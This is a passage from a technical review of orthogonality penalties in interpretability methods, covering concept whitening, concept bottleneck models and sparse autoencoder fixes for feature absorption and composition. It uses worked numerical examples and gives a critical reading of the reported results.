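Suppose a two-neuron layer has four equally common representations, (7, 5), (5, 7), (3, 1) and (1, 3), and that beds give (7, 5) and aeroplanes (3, 1). Their representations have a cosine similarity of 0.96, mostly because all four points lie on the same side of the origin. Subtracting the mean, (4, 4), leaves (3, 1) for beds and (−1, −3) for aeroplanes. One way to whiten the layer is to use a quarter of the sum of these entries and half their difference as the new units. Beds become (1, 1) and aeroplanes (−1, 1), which are orthogonal, but both have a value of 1 on the second unit. Turning the axes by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), gives (1.41, 0) for beds and (0, 1.41) for aeroplanes.

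Training alternates between 20 ordinary batches, which lower the classification loss while the axes stay fixed, and one batch of concept examples, which adjusts the axes while everything else stays fixed. The concept labels therefore never directly change the weights that compute the representation, much as with gradient detachment. The layer itself whitens the representation and keeps the axes orthogonal, so there is no loss weight to choose.

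Chen and colleagues tested this on Places365, a large set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. For the concept examples, they cut out objects of 80 kinds from another dataset. They replaced one layer in already trained networks and trained them for one more pass through the data. The figures below are the percentages of scenes classified correctly, averaged over five runs with three random concepts each and over different choices of layer.

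| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

The largest change is a loss of 0.6 points. If the original networks did not get the extra pass through the data, the comparison slightly favours whitening. Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than 0.5 points, but nine is still a small share of the 512 axes in one of its late layers.

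### Separated pictures and readable axes

Chen and colleagues measured how well whitening separates concepts by comparing the representations of pictures of seven concepts in a late layer of ResNet18. Pictures of different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 in the ordinary network and 0.05 in the whitened one. They also divided the similarity between concepts by the similarity within them, and this ratio fell from 0.94 to 0.35. These figures imply that whitening also reduced the similarity between pictures of the same concept, from roughly 0.8 to roughly 0.14, though by less than it reduced the similarity between different concepts.

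A third network replaced whitening with an extra loss that trained its first few neurons to classify the concepts, one neuron per concept. Its ratio was 0.85, hardly better than the ordinary network's. Chen and colleagues conclude that concepts may not be orthogonal even when units classify them well, and that whitening is therefore crucial.

The first conclusion is right, but the second depends on what the reader wants to do. If beds give activations of (1, 0, 10) and aeroplanes (0, 1, 10), the first two neurons identify them perfectly, although the cosine similarity is 0.99. Someone who reads one neuron at a time therefore loses nothing, but someone who compares whole representations or edits the network along a concept's average direction needs the separation.

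The AUROC is a better test for reading single axes, and at layer 16 it was 0.99 for aeroplanes, 0.97 for people and 0.91 for beds. The whitened axes generally did better than directions that Chen and colleagues had fitted to ordinary networks after training. However, the comparison favoured the whitened axes, because the other directions had been fitted to tell cut-out objects from whole scenes and were then tested on telling one kind of cut-out from 79 others. Chen and colleagues did not include the network with the concept-classification loss in this comparison, though it would have been a fairer one to compare against.

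The layer also limits what an axis can represent. At layer 2, white or grey objects on a blue background scored highest on the aeroplane axis, and a blue bed ranked higher on it than on the bed axis. An axis is named after the pictures used to choose it, and in an early layer those pictures may have little in common beyond colour.

Most axes have no label. Chen and colleagues also trained a whitened network to recognise malignant skin lesions, with one axis for patients under 20 and one for lesions of at least 10 mm. To measure how much the network relied on an axis, they shuffled its values between images and recorded the rise in the loss. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference. The size axis mattered more than about three quarters of the 512 axes. The most important axis, which seemed to respond to the borders of lesions, had no label; whitening had only decorrelated it from the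 others.

The whitened network classified the lesions with 72.26% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, and the ordinary network with 71.65%. Chen and colleagues suggest that whitening acted as a regulariser. With about 1,800 test images, each figure is uncertain by at least a percentage point, so the gain may be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also concede that complete decorrelation may be too strict for related concepts such as "aeroplane" and "sky". If the example pictures of both had the same average, say (1, 1) after whitening, the best pair of orthogonal axes would be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each axis would lie 45 degrees away from the average of the pictures meant to define it. They propose grouping related concepts and decorrelating only the groups from each other.

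### The cooperative bottleneck model

A whitened network can use all its axes, named or not, to classify scenes. In a concept bottleneck model, the output depends only on the concept scores, which usually makes the model less accurate. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tried to recover the lost accuracy by adding two losses.

Their cooperative model computes a feature vector q for each picture. One linear layer predicts the concepts from q, and another predicts the class, such as the species of a bird, directly from q. A separate predictor then computes the final answer from the concept scores, as in any bottleneck model. The direct prediction is there only to shape q during training. The total loss is

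L = L_task + α L_concept + β L_direct + γ L_orth

with α, β and γ all set to 0.01 in the main experiments. L_orth is the concept orthogonal loss.

They tested the model on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used, on photographs of 50 animal species, and on tissue images from 13 types of cancer. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Model | Birds | Animals | Tumours |
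|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.3 | 96.2 | 51.1 |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1 | 95.4 | 49.6 |
| Cooperative model | 83.6 | 96.6 | 53.4 |
| Cooperative model with orthogonal loss | 84.1 | 97.0 | 54.2 |

On the bird dataset, the full model beats the joint bottleneck by 4.0 points, of which 3.5 come from the cooperative design and 0.5 from the orthogonal loss. It beats the ordinary network by 1.8 points, and the orthogonal loss again contributes 0.5. The claim that the model overcomes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability therefore depends mainly on the direct label loss, which is unrelated to keeping concepts distinct.

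The reported spreads for the last two bird results are 0.3 and 0.2 points. If these are standard deviations over three runs, the gain of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.2, so it is probably real. On the tumour images, the gain of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.7.

The cooperative model's accuracy may not come entirely from its concepts. With a random tenth of the bird concepts, it got 81.4% of the species right, while a bottleneck trained independently on the same labels got 33.6%. This gap suggests a good deal of leakage.

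### A loss on pairs of pictures

The concept orthogonal loss sounds like a penalty on the directions of concepts, but no concept has a direction in its formula. It compares the feature vectors of whole pictures:

L_orth = (1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|

In the loss, the cosine similarity of each pair of pictures in a batch counts towards d₁ once for every concept on which their labels agree, and towards d₂ once for every concept on which they differ. Labels agree when both pictures lack a concept as well as when both have it. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou write d₁ and d₂ as sums but describe their target values as 1 and 0, which makes sense only if d₁ and d₂ are averages.

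Take two birds and three labels:

| | Hooked beak | Red wings | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bird | yes | yes | no |
| Second bird | yes | no | no |

The birds have the same beak and tail but different wings. Let s be the cosine similarity of their feature vectors. Since there is only one pair, d₁ and d₂ both equal s, so the loss is 1 − s + λ|s|. The matching beak and tail pull the two vectors together, while the different wings push them apart.

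The value of λ determines which force is stronger. At λ = 1 they cancel, and every s from 0 to 1 gives a loss of 1. At λ = 10 the loss is lowest when the vectors are orthogonal, even though the birds share two of their three labels. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou chose λ = 0.05, which makes the loss lowest when the vectors point the same way, even though only one of the birds has red wings.

In a larger batch with a positive d₂, the loss pushes a pair apart only if its ratio of differing to matching labels is more than 1/λ times the ratio for the whole batch, or 20 times at λ = 0.05. The bird dataset has 312 attributes. If each bird had 30 of them, two birds with none in common would agree on 252 and differ on 60. The loss would push even these two apart only if the average pair in the batch differed on fewer than four attributes. By this arithmetic, the term mostly pulls pictures together, and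 the other losses have to keep them apart.

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou acknowledge the "opposing forces" on pictures with partly overlapping concepts. They think the result is a large set of sparse features that represent combinations of concepts, from which the next layer can work out each concept. In support, they show that activations are mostly near zero when the loss is used. But accuracy hardly depended on λ. As λ rose from 0.05 to 10, accuracy on the birds stayed between 83.6% and 84.1%, with no steady trend until a small drop at the end. If pushing pictures apart were responsible for the gain, a 200-fold increase in its weight should have made more difference.

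They also tested the loss on highly correlated concepts by adding copies of existing ones to the list. Accuracy on the birds stayed between 83.2% and 83.9%, which they take as a sign of robustness. However, the test shows little, because copying every concept doubles the number of times each pair counts towards d₁ and d₂, so both averages stay the same. This loss does not penalise identical concepts, whereas a penalty on concept directions would have pushed each concept and its copy towards right angles.

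### Better concept scores

The orthogonal loss affected the concept scores more than the final answers. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou added it to six kinds of bottleneck model, and the share of bird attributes predicted correctly rose in all of them. It rose from 93.2% to 96.4% in the joint bottleneck and from 93.9% to 97.3% in the cooperative model. In the independent bottleneck, whose concept layer is not trained on the task loss, it rose only from 96.6% to 97.2%.

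This pattern suggests another explanation for the gain. The orthogonal loss depends on the concept labels, so it gives the encoder extra training on them whether or not anything becomes orthogonal. The ordinary concept loss had a weight of only 0.01, and the models in which the task loss competes with it gained most. A useful control would be the cooperative model with a heavier concept loss and no orthogonal loss.

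The weight γ of the orthogonal loss shows what a stronger term does on the birds:

| γ | Species correct (%) | Concepts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.6 | 93.9 |
| 0.01 | 84.1 | 97.3 |
| 0.1 | 83.2 | 97.4 |

Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.1 improves concept prediction by 0.1 points but worsens species classification by 0.9 points, which more than cancels the original gain. Three settings are too few to trace a Pareto front, but they fit the usual pattern, in which a small weight does not hurt task performance and a larger one does.

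High concept accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are distinct. If each bird had 30 of the 312 attributes, a model that always answered "absent" would be right 90% of the time. Even perfect accuracy does not rule out leakage or entangled concepts, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) explains, because a concept's score can be on the correct side of the threshold and still carry information about other concepts.

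The same work describes a more direct measure, the oracle impurity score, which compares the relations among the learned concepts with those among the true labels. A score of 0 means that the learned concepts have no relations beyond those in the labels, and 1 means complete misalignment. Unlike a decorrelation penalty, it does not penalize a model for relating "bald" to "beard" if the two really occur together. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou report 0.19 for the joint bottleneck and 0.14 for the cooperative model with the orthogonal loss. The lower score is the best evidence that their concepts are more distinct, but the two models differ in two losses, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped.

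One experiment tested the models on data unlike the training data. Each bird species had its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures but only 30% of the test pictures. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 86.9% on familiar backgrounds to 27.7% on the changed ones. The joint bottleneck reached 32.9% there, the cooperative model 35.4%, and the cooperative model with the orthogonal loss 36.2%. The orthogonal loss added only 0.8 points, which is small next to the spreads of 2.5 and 2.7 points.

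Other tests used hair colour as a misleading cue in photographs of celebrities, added blur, snow and similar damage to the pictures, or added noise to the concept labels. The orthogonal loss raised the average result by 0.3 to 0.8 points in all seven comparisons, including the changed backgrounds. This consistency makes a small benefit plausible, but most of the improvement on the changed backgrounds occurred without this loss.

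### Adjusting directions after training

Erogullari and colleagues apply an orthogonality penalty to concept directions only after the network has finished training. The network's weights do not change, so the penalty cannot make it worse at its task, but it can make each direction track its concept less well.

A moderate penalty slightly improved this tracking when training began from random directions. The result was less favourable when Erogullari and colleagues began from directions that were already trained. They used two networks on the celebrity photographs and on computer-generated birds, in which each type of beak came with a particular type of tail 70% of the time. The directions became almost perfectly orthogonal within 300 passes through the data. In most runs their average AUROC rose at first, then gradually settled at a slightly lower level. The best directions may therefore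 appear before the directions are fully orthogonal, and Erogullari and colleagues suggest stopping early if the AUROC falls too far.

Orthogonality most clearly helps to isolate a concept. Erogullari and colleagues traced the score along a direction back to the pixels that raised or lowered it. With the original directions, a necktie lowered the score for blond hair because few blond people in the photographs wore one, but this effect was much weaker with the orthogonal directions. In their date-stamp experiment, the orthogonal directions also increased the share of the stamp's score that came from the stamp itself.

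However, a cleaner direction can give a misleading picture of the network, which matters for explaining its decisions but not for editing images. These networks were trained to recognise blond hair, and a necktie may actually make a network less likely to predict it. The orthogonal direction is then a better detector of blond hair than the one the network uses, and someone who inspects it could overlook the network's dependence on neckties.

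### Orthogonal weights without labels

A model that learns its concepts without labels gives a useful comparison, because its orthogonality term acts on the concepts during training. Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, trained a bird classifier with 256 such concepts. An image generator redraws the bird from the concepts, so people can raise one concept and see what changes. The orthogonality loss pushes the weight vectors that compute the concepts towards right angles. Parekh and colleagues trained the model with and without it:

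| Measure | With the loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Species correct (%) | 79.44 | 79.25 |
| Pixel error of the redrawn picture | 0.161 | 0.171 |
| Perceptual distance from the original | 0.545 | 0.556 |
| Distance between the sets of real and redrawn pictures (FID) | 15.85 | 9.43 |

The gain in accuracy is 0.19 points. If the test set is about half of the 11,788 photographs, that is about 11 more photographs classified correctly, and without repeated runs it could easily be chance. The two measures that compare each picture with its original improve slightly, while the FID, for which lower is also better, gets much worse. The FID is a doubtful guide here, because it improved when Parekh and colleagues cut the number of concepts from 256 to 64, although the redrawn pictures then looked less like the originals.

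Like the small changes from concept whitening and the concept orthogonal loss, this result gives little sign that orthogonality terms reduce accuracy at the modest strengths designers choose. The evidence that these terms make concepts distinct is weaker. Several of these methods directly impose low cosines, so finding them after training mainly confirms that the optimisation worked.

Parekh and colleagues kept their orthogonality loss partly because, without it, several concepts for the same species more often seemed to capture the same thing. The loss is meant to reduce this duplication, but they judged its effect by looking at examples. Counting duplicate concepts with and without the loss would have tested it properly. The loss also does nothing to stop a single concept from combining several features. In their model for photographs of faces, which used the same loss, raising one concept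 made the eyes squint and added a beard.

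## Orthogonality and consistency terms in sparse autoencoders

A latent in a sparse autoencoder can mix two features, like the concept in Parekh and colleagues' face model that combines squinting and beards. Researchers distinguish three such faults, called splitting, absorption and composition. Some add loss terms to reduce them, and others change the autoencoder's structure.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

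*C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) illustrates feature splitting with a dictionary that has separate latents for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics. Researchers usually measure splitting with first-letter concepts, such as "starts with the letter S", because the right answer is known for every word. They count how many latents a simple classifier needs to recognise each concept well. A score of 1 means that one latent per letter is enough.

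In feature absorption, a general latent stays off for some inputs that fit its label. For example, a latent for words that start with S may stay off for "short" and "small" because each of those words has its own latent that also encodes "starts with S". Someone who trusts the general latent's label will then be wrong about those words. The absorption rate is the share of cases in which a word-specific latent activates in place of the general one.

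In feature composition, one latent merges features that occur independently. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, describe a latent for red triangles in a dictionary that should have one for red and one for triangles. The usual measure of composition averages each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other decoder direction. A high average suggests composition because composites tend to share parts. If red, blue, triangle and square have orthogonal directions of equal length, latents for red triangles and red squares have a cosine similarity of 0.5. But latents for red triangles and blue squares have a similarity of 0, so the measure can miss composition. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tests for it more directly by training a second autoencoder to rebuild the latents' directions from a smaller set.

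### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose the language model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and whatever is specific to "short" as (0, 1). Three inputs contain other S-words and are each represented as (3, 0). A fourth contains "short" and is represented as (3, 4).

With a separate latent for each feature, the general latent has activations of 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the specific one has 0, 0, 0 and 4, so the L1 penalty is 16. If the specific latent instead has the direction (0.6, 0.8), an activation of 5 reconstructs (3, 4) by itself. The general latent can then stay off for "short", which lowers the L1 penalty to 9 + 5 = 14. Both versions reconstruct all four inputs exactly, so the L1 penalty favors the second, even though its general latent misses an input that contains the general feature.

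TopK has the same bias. On the fourth input, separate latents use two of the k places, while absorption uses one and frees the other for another latent. Till made a similar argument about composition in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), that an L1 penalty may lead latents to learn common combinations of features.

### Penalising similar directions

The absorbing latent in the example has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the general one. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises high cosines like this one between decoder directions. For each latent, it finds the most similar other direction and adds a penalty on their cosine. If the penalty keeps the two directions in the example at (1, 0) and (0, 1), leaving the general latent off for "short" adds 9 to the squared reconstruction error, whereas before it added nothing.

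The cosine matrix for a dictionary of 65,536 latents has more than four billion entries, too many to compute at every step. OrtSAE instead shuffles the latents, divides them into chunks and finds the direction most similar to each latent within its chunk. Jin and colleagues, who retrained OrtSAE for a comparison, used chunks of 8,192, which cuts the number of cosines to an eighth. They also applied the penalty only at every fifth step, with five times the weight. Any two latents land in the same chunk about one time in eight, so the method compares them about 6,000 times over roughly 244,000 training steps. With a fixed chunk size, the computation grows in proportion to the number of latents instead of its square.

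Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption, 15% less composition and 9% more distinct features than in ordinary autoencoders. They also report a 6% improvement in removing misleading cues, with similar results on other practical tests. A rougher experiment had already suggested that an orthogonality penalty would make reconstruction only slightly worse. A commenter on Till's post trained 8,192 latents on a one-layer model with and without the penalty. The reconstruction score was 0.828 with it and 0.846 without it, at about the same sparsity.

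### Comparing activations across inputs

The L1 penalty and TopK judge each input separately, so neither can detect that a latent is active for some S-words and off for others. The C²R loss of Jin and colleagues, short for "cross-sample consistency regularization", looks at a whole batch. For n latents it is

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

where j is the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to that of latent i, and ρᵢ is their cosine similarity, replaced by zero if it is negative. ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the batch.

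To analyse the part in brackets, Jin and colleagues let α be the share of the general feature that the specific latent takes over. On the fourth input, the general latent then has an activation of 3(1 − α) and the specific one has √((3α)² + 4²). (Their formula for the direction of the mixed latent contradicts their text at α = 0, so the directions here are the ones these activations require.)

| | α = 0 | α = 0.43 | α = 1 |
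|---|---|---|---|
| General latent | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 1.7 | 3, 3, 3, 0 |
| Specific latent | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4.2 | 0, 0, 0, 5 |
| L1 penalty | 16 | 14.9 | 14 |
| Sum of batch norms | 10 | 9.67 | 10.2 |
| Cosine of the two directions | 0 | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| Squared cosine × sum of norms | 0 | 0.9 | 3.7 |

The sum of batch norms is lower for full separation than for full absorption, which reverses the preference of the L1 penalty. Jin and colleagues call this a theoretical guarantee, and it holds under a condition. Let A be the sum of the general feature's squared values over inputs without the specific feature, here 27, and B the sum of the specific feature's squared values, here 16. The sum of norms rises with α only if

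α ≥ 1 / (1 + √(A/B))

which is 0.43 in the example. Above this threshold, the sum of norms pushes the latents apart. Below it, the same sum pushes towards more absorption, so its minimum is at the threshold and not at zero.

Jin and colleagues checked the condition on 4,555 pairs of absorbing latents in trained autoencoders and found that it held for 88.1% of them. The median ratio of A to B was about 82, which gives a threshold of about 0.10. For a typical pair, the batch norms alone would therefore reduce absorption to about 10% of the general feature. The pairs that failed the condition already had little absorption.

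The complete loss also multiplies the norms by the squared cosine, and with this factor full separation has the lowest loss in the example. OrtSAE already penalises the cosine, so the last step from partial to full separation comes from the orthogonality part of C²R, not from consistency across inputs.

C²R still differs from OrtSAE in scaling its penalty by how strongly both latents are active, so the penalty has little effect on rare latents. Jin and colleagues argue that a uniform penalty can drive rare latents away from good directions before they settle. Consistent with this, they found that 4.6% of latents (about 3,000) were dead in OrtSAE, compared with 0.9% in C²R and less than 0.1% without either term.

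### Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder

Absorption arises between general and specific features, so another remedy is to put them in different parts of the autoencoder. A Matryoshka autoencoder orders its latents and is trained to reconstruct the input from progressively larger groups of them, using each group alone. Jin and colleagues used the first 2,048 latents, then the first 8,192, and so on up to all 65,536.

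If the smallest group in the example contains only the general latent, the group's squared error on "short" rises from 16 to 25 when that latent is off. The loss now penalizes the exception, even though the full dictionary could reconstruct the input without the general latent. However, the early latents must contribute to several reconstructions at once, which can make the full reconstruction worse.

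The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues goes further by assigning a parent to many of its latents and allowing a child to be active only when its parent is. If the general latent is off for "short", its child is off too, and the reconstruction is missing all of (3, 4). The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at each level of the tree, and training periodically moves dead children to parents that need more children.

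Cao and colleagues compared these designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents. Tree and Matryoshka autoencoders both had less splitting, absorption and composition than TopK. Matryoshka had slightly less composition than Tree, while Tree reconstructed the activations best. However, the Tree autoencoder had many dead latents, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its rigid structure.

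A rule about when latents are active does not guarantee that parent and child have related meanings. In one Tree SAE, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political words counted as its child by the usual measure of co-activation. Cao and colleagues add a second test, which requires the directions of both parent and child to resemble that of the child's concept. Orthogonal latents can pass this test. In the S-word example, the concept "short" has direction (0.6, 0.8), so its cosine is 0.6 with the general latent and 0.8 with the specific one.

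Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, combine structure with an orthogonality term. Their design attaches a small autoencoder to each latent of a top-level one, so a latent for dogs can have sublatents for corgis and greyhounds. One trained latent for marriage had sublatents for divorce, engagement and weddings. The term applies to the m top-level latents:

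L_ortho = ‖ED − diag(ED)‖ / (m² − m)

The rows of E are the encoder directions, which determine when each latent is active, and the columns of D are the decoder directions. The loss pushes each latent's encoder direction towards being orthogonal to the decoder directions of all other latents, a property called bi-orthogonality.

Bi-orthogonality is a weaker constraint than orthogonality between decoder directions, because it allows related concepts to have similar decoder directions. The earlier directions for beak and feathers, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), have a cosine of 0.8, but the bi-orthogonality loss is zero if the encoder uses their reading directions, (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1). However, the loss cannot reach zero if more latents than there are dimensions respond to their own decoder directions, because the rank of the matrix ED is at most the number of dimensions.

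Muchane and colleagues hoped the term would prevent redundant latents, but they are "unsure whether this term actually achieves this goal" because they know of no good way to measure this. They found that it greatly reduced the number of dead latents, the opposite of OrtSAE's effect. This is probably because the term changes the encoder directions of inactive latents as well, which can make them active again. A penalty on decoder directions alone cannot do that. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, their autoencoder reconstructed activations better than TopK and did less damage to the language model's predictions, but they credit the hierarchical architecture for this and don't consider the orthogonality term crucial.

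Orthogonality can also come from the way an autoencoder selects its latents. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the encoder picks the latent that best matches the representation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. Each new remainder is orthogonal to the direction just used. In the GPT-2 experiments of Cao and colleagues, this method had the best reconstruction, but it had more splitting and absorption than TopK, and its decoder directions were more similar to each other. Keeping each remainder orthogonal to the last direction evidently does not make the dictionary orthogonal.

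### A comparison with the same model and data

Comparing scores across papers is risky because the language model, layer and sparsity differ. Jin and colleagues trained BatchTopK, Matryoshka, OrtSAE and C²R autoencoders under the same conditions, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, 500 million tokens and an average of 100 active latents per token. The other three designs build on BatchTopK, and C²R had a loss weight of 5. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

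| Method | Absorption rate | Composition | Latents per letter | KL divergence left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.333 | 1.10 | 3.79 ± 0.06 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.07 | 4.03 ± 0.08 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.104 | 1.06 | 3.85 ± 0.06 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.099 | 1.04 | 3.72 ± 0.04 |

The last column shows how much the reconstructions change the language model's output, as a share of the change from replacing the activations with zeros. Jin and colleagues measured fidelity through the output and did not report explained variance. They found that all the methods except Matryoshka fully recovered the cross-entropy loss, although the KL figures show that the output still changed.

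Both added losses more than halve absorption. The intervals for OrtSAE and C²R overlap, so this comparison does not establish that C²R is better. Matryoshka has roughly half the absorption of C²R, although Jin and colleagues write that C²R is consistently best on this measure.

The splitting scores are weak evidence for a difference between BatchTopK and C²R. They average over 26 letters, so one extra latent for one letter raises the score by 0.04, and the whole gap between the two methods amounts to one extra latent for one or two letters. The absorption rates also come from spelling, so they don't measure how often a latent for deception or medical advice has exceptions.

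Jin and colleagues prefer C²R to Matryoshka because it preserves reconstruction. On these averages, Matryoshka leaves about 6% more KL divergence than BatchTopK. But in another of their tables BatchTopK leaves 4.02%, almost the same as Matryoshka's average here. At layer 20, Matryoshka leaves slightly less than BatchTopK and the same as C²R. On Qwen3-8B, a larger model, BatchTopK leaves 1.11%, C²R 1.26% and Matryoshka 1.30%, so C²R loses nearly as much as Matryoshka. Absorption on that model was below 1% even for BatchTopK, so there was little absorption for any method to reduce.

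Scores can also depend heavily on the set-up. In this comparison, OrtSAE cuts absorption by 57%, close to the 65% Korznikov and colleagues reported, but it cuts composition by 69%, compared with their 15%. A stronger penalty or a different measure of composition could explain the difference in composition.

Jin and colleagues also varied the weight λ of the C²R loss, including zero:

| λ | Absorption rate | Composition | KL divergence left (%) |
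|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 4.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.193 | 0.294 | 3.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.214 | 3.62 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.099 | 3.71 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 4.79 |

Up to λ = 5, the loss reduces both faults without a visible drawback. Doubling λ to 10 lowers absorption by a further 0.016 but increases the remaining KL divergence by 29%. The apparent improvement between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1 may be due to chance, since BatchTopK's average over five runs, 3.79%, is much closer to the other values.

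### What low similarity is evidence of

The composition score is an average of high cosine similarities, which OrtSAE and C²R both penalise during training, so a lower score mainly shows that the penalty worked.

A dictionary can score well on orthogonality without having learned anything. Among 65,536 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a direction's highest cosine with any other is typically about 0.09. At λ = 5, OrtSAE and C²R score 0.104 and 0.099, so both are less orthogonal than random directions. C²R with λ = 10 scores 0.078, below the random level. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that autoencoders with decoders frozen at random directions were much worse than fully trained ones at causal editing.

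A related problem affects the finding that sparsity makes directions nearly orthogonal without any penalty, which *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) reports for autoencoders on Gemma and Llama models. The paper uses an inner product adjusted by the matrix (DDᵀ)⁻¹, where D holds the decoder directions. This adjustment spreads the directions evenly over the available dimensions, however they were arranged before. If they also end up with similar lengths, their average squared cosine is close to the smallest possible value by construction, even if some pairs are nearly identical.

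Absorption and similarity can move in opposite directions. Jin and colleagues trained a version of C²R that applied the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of to nearest neighbours. Compared with normal C²R, absorption fell to 0.026, but composition rose to 0.566, well above the 0.332 of BatchTopK. Another version, without the cosine weighting, left 15.6% of the KL divergence, about four times as much as normal C²R, yet it had the best readability score in the test, 0.987 compared with 0.924. So neither a high readability score nor a low absorption rate is enough to identify a good autoencoder.

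Editing tests are more informative because they measure something that the losses do not train. One test switches off the latents associated with a misleading cue and measures how well this repairs a classifier that had relied on the cue. Another switches off the latents for one class and checks that a classifier for that class changes while the others do not. Jin and colleagues report these scores, where higher is better:

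| Method | Removing a misleading cue | Targeting one class |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| BatchTopK | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| OrtSAE | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C²R | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka | 0.117 | 0.037 |

OrtSAE and C²R both improve on BatchTopK, so their penalties do more than lower their own losses. But Matryoshka has the best results on both tests, although its directions are nearly twice as similar as those of C²R. The ranking of the three remedies matches their absorption rates, not their composition scores. With so few methods and no error ranges, these results only weakly suggest that making general latents fire without exceptions matters more for editing than separating the directions.

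On a causal-editing test like the one with Paris and Tokyo, C²R performed about as well as BatchTopK. Average readability scores were also nearly identical across the four methods in the main comparison, ranging from 0.930 to 0.931.

Jin and colleagues concede that C²R may suppress features that are distinct but similar. Sibling concepts are a likely case, because the geometry that Muchane and colleagues build on places dog breeds together in a low-dimensional space. If five breeds form a pentagon, like the features in the toy network, a penalty on high cosines would push neighbours away from the directions that the language model uses.

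### Edits that leave the rest alone

Miller and colleagues tested orthogonality as a way to change a single concept without disturbing others. Adding δ along one latent's direction changes the reading along another's by δ times the cosine between the two directions. An edit of size 200 shifts the second reading by 20 if the cosine is 0.1 and by 3 if it is 0.015.

They prove an upper limit on the resulting change in the output, and this limit grows with the average squared cosine between directions. The limit cannot be small in a crowded dictionary. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the squared cosines between one direction and all the others add up to at least 27 on average, however well training goes. The total squared disturbance is therefore at least 27 times the square of the edit on average. Lower cosines can help only by spreading the disturbance so thinly that no single concept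 changes much.

Their experiment is unusual in making the autoencoder part of the language model. They inserted a TopK autoencoder after layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, so the later layers receive only its reconstruction. An orthogonality penalty could therefore make the model worse at its task.

At each step, the penalty adds up the squared inner products of all pairs among 1,024 randomly chosen latents. Unlike C²R, it penalises negative cosines as well as positive ones. Miller and colleagues trained with penalty weights of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, then froze the decoder and retrained the language model on mathematics problems with the decoder in place.

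They found 12 latents for male first names and took 30 word problems about men. In each problem, they replaced the latent for the original name with that of another, which gave 3,960 edits. The new name appeared in 62.2% of the answers without a penalty, and this share rose with every increase in the penalty's weight, reaching 74.9% at the strongest. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

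All four autoencoders started from the same trained autoencoder, and the name latents kept their positions in the dictionary. The comparison therefore tests nearly the same latents under different geometry, so it is better evidence for orthogonality than a comparison between unrelated dictionaries. The reported uncertainty covers the choice of examples but not differences between training runs. In a similar experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, with 14,336 latents, stronger penalties also made the new name appear more often.

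The orthogonality penalty made the inserted concept more likely to appear, but it did not consistently preserve the rest of the text. Miller and colleagues measured the share of the original answer that survived the edit in its original order. This share was 0.763 without the penalty and 0.773 with the strongest one, but only 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker ones. With the penalty, it rose from 0.761 to 0.819 for edits that replaced one animal with another, but went from 0.898 to 0.894 for places.

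The strongest penalty also left only about two thirds as many latents in use. Miller and colleagues think this may be an inherent effect of strict orthogonality. If so, the model keeps its accuracy on school mathematics with fewer latents, which might not be enough for more varied text.

Changing a name does not change the arithmetic, as they acknowledge, so the stable accuracy is only weak evidence of isolation. A harder test would edit a quantity in the problem, such as the number of apples someone buys, and check that the answer changes to the new correct value while the names, objects and steps of the calculation stay the same.

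## Stability

Researchers use the word "stability" for three properties of a unit or an explanation:

- Under input changes, a small change to the input changes the explanation only a little.
- Across seeds, training again from another random start gives the same units.
- Over training, a unit keeps its meaning from one training step to a later one.

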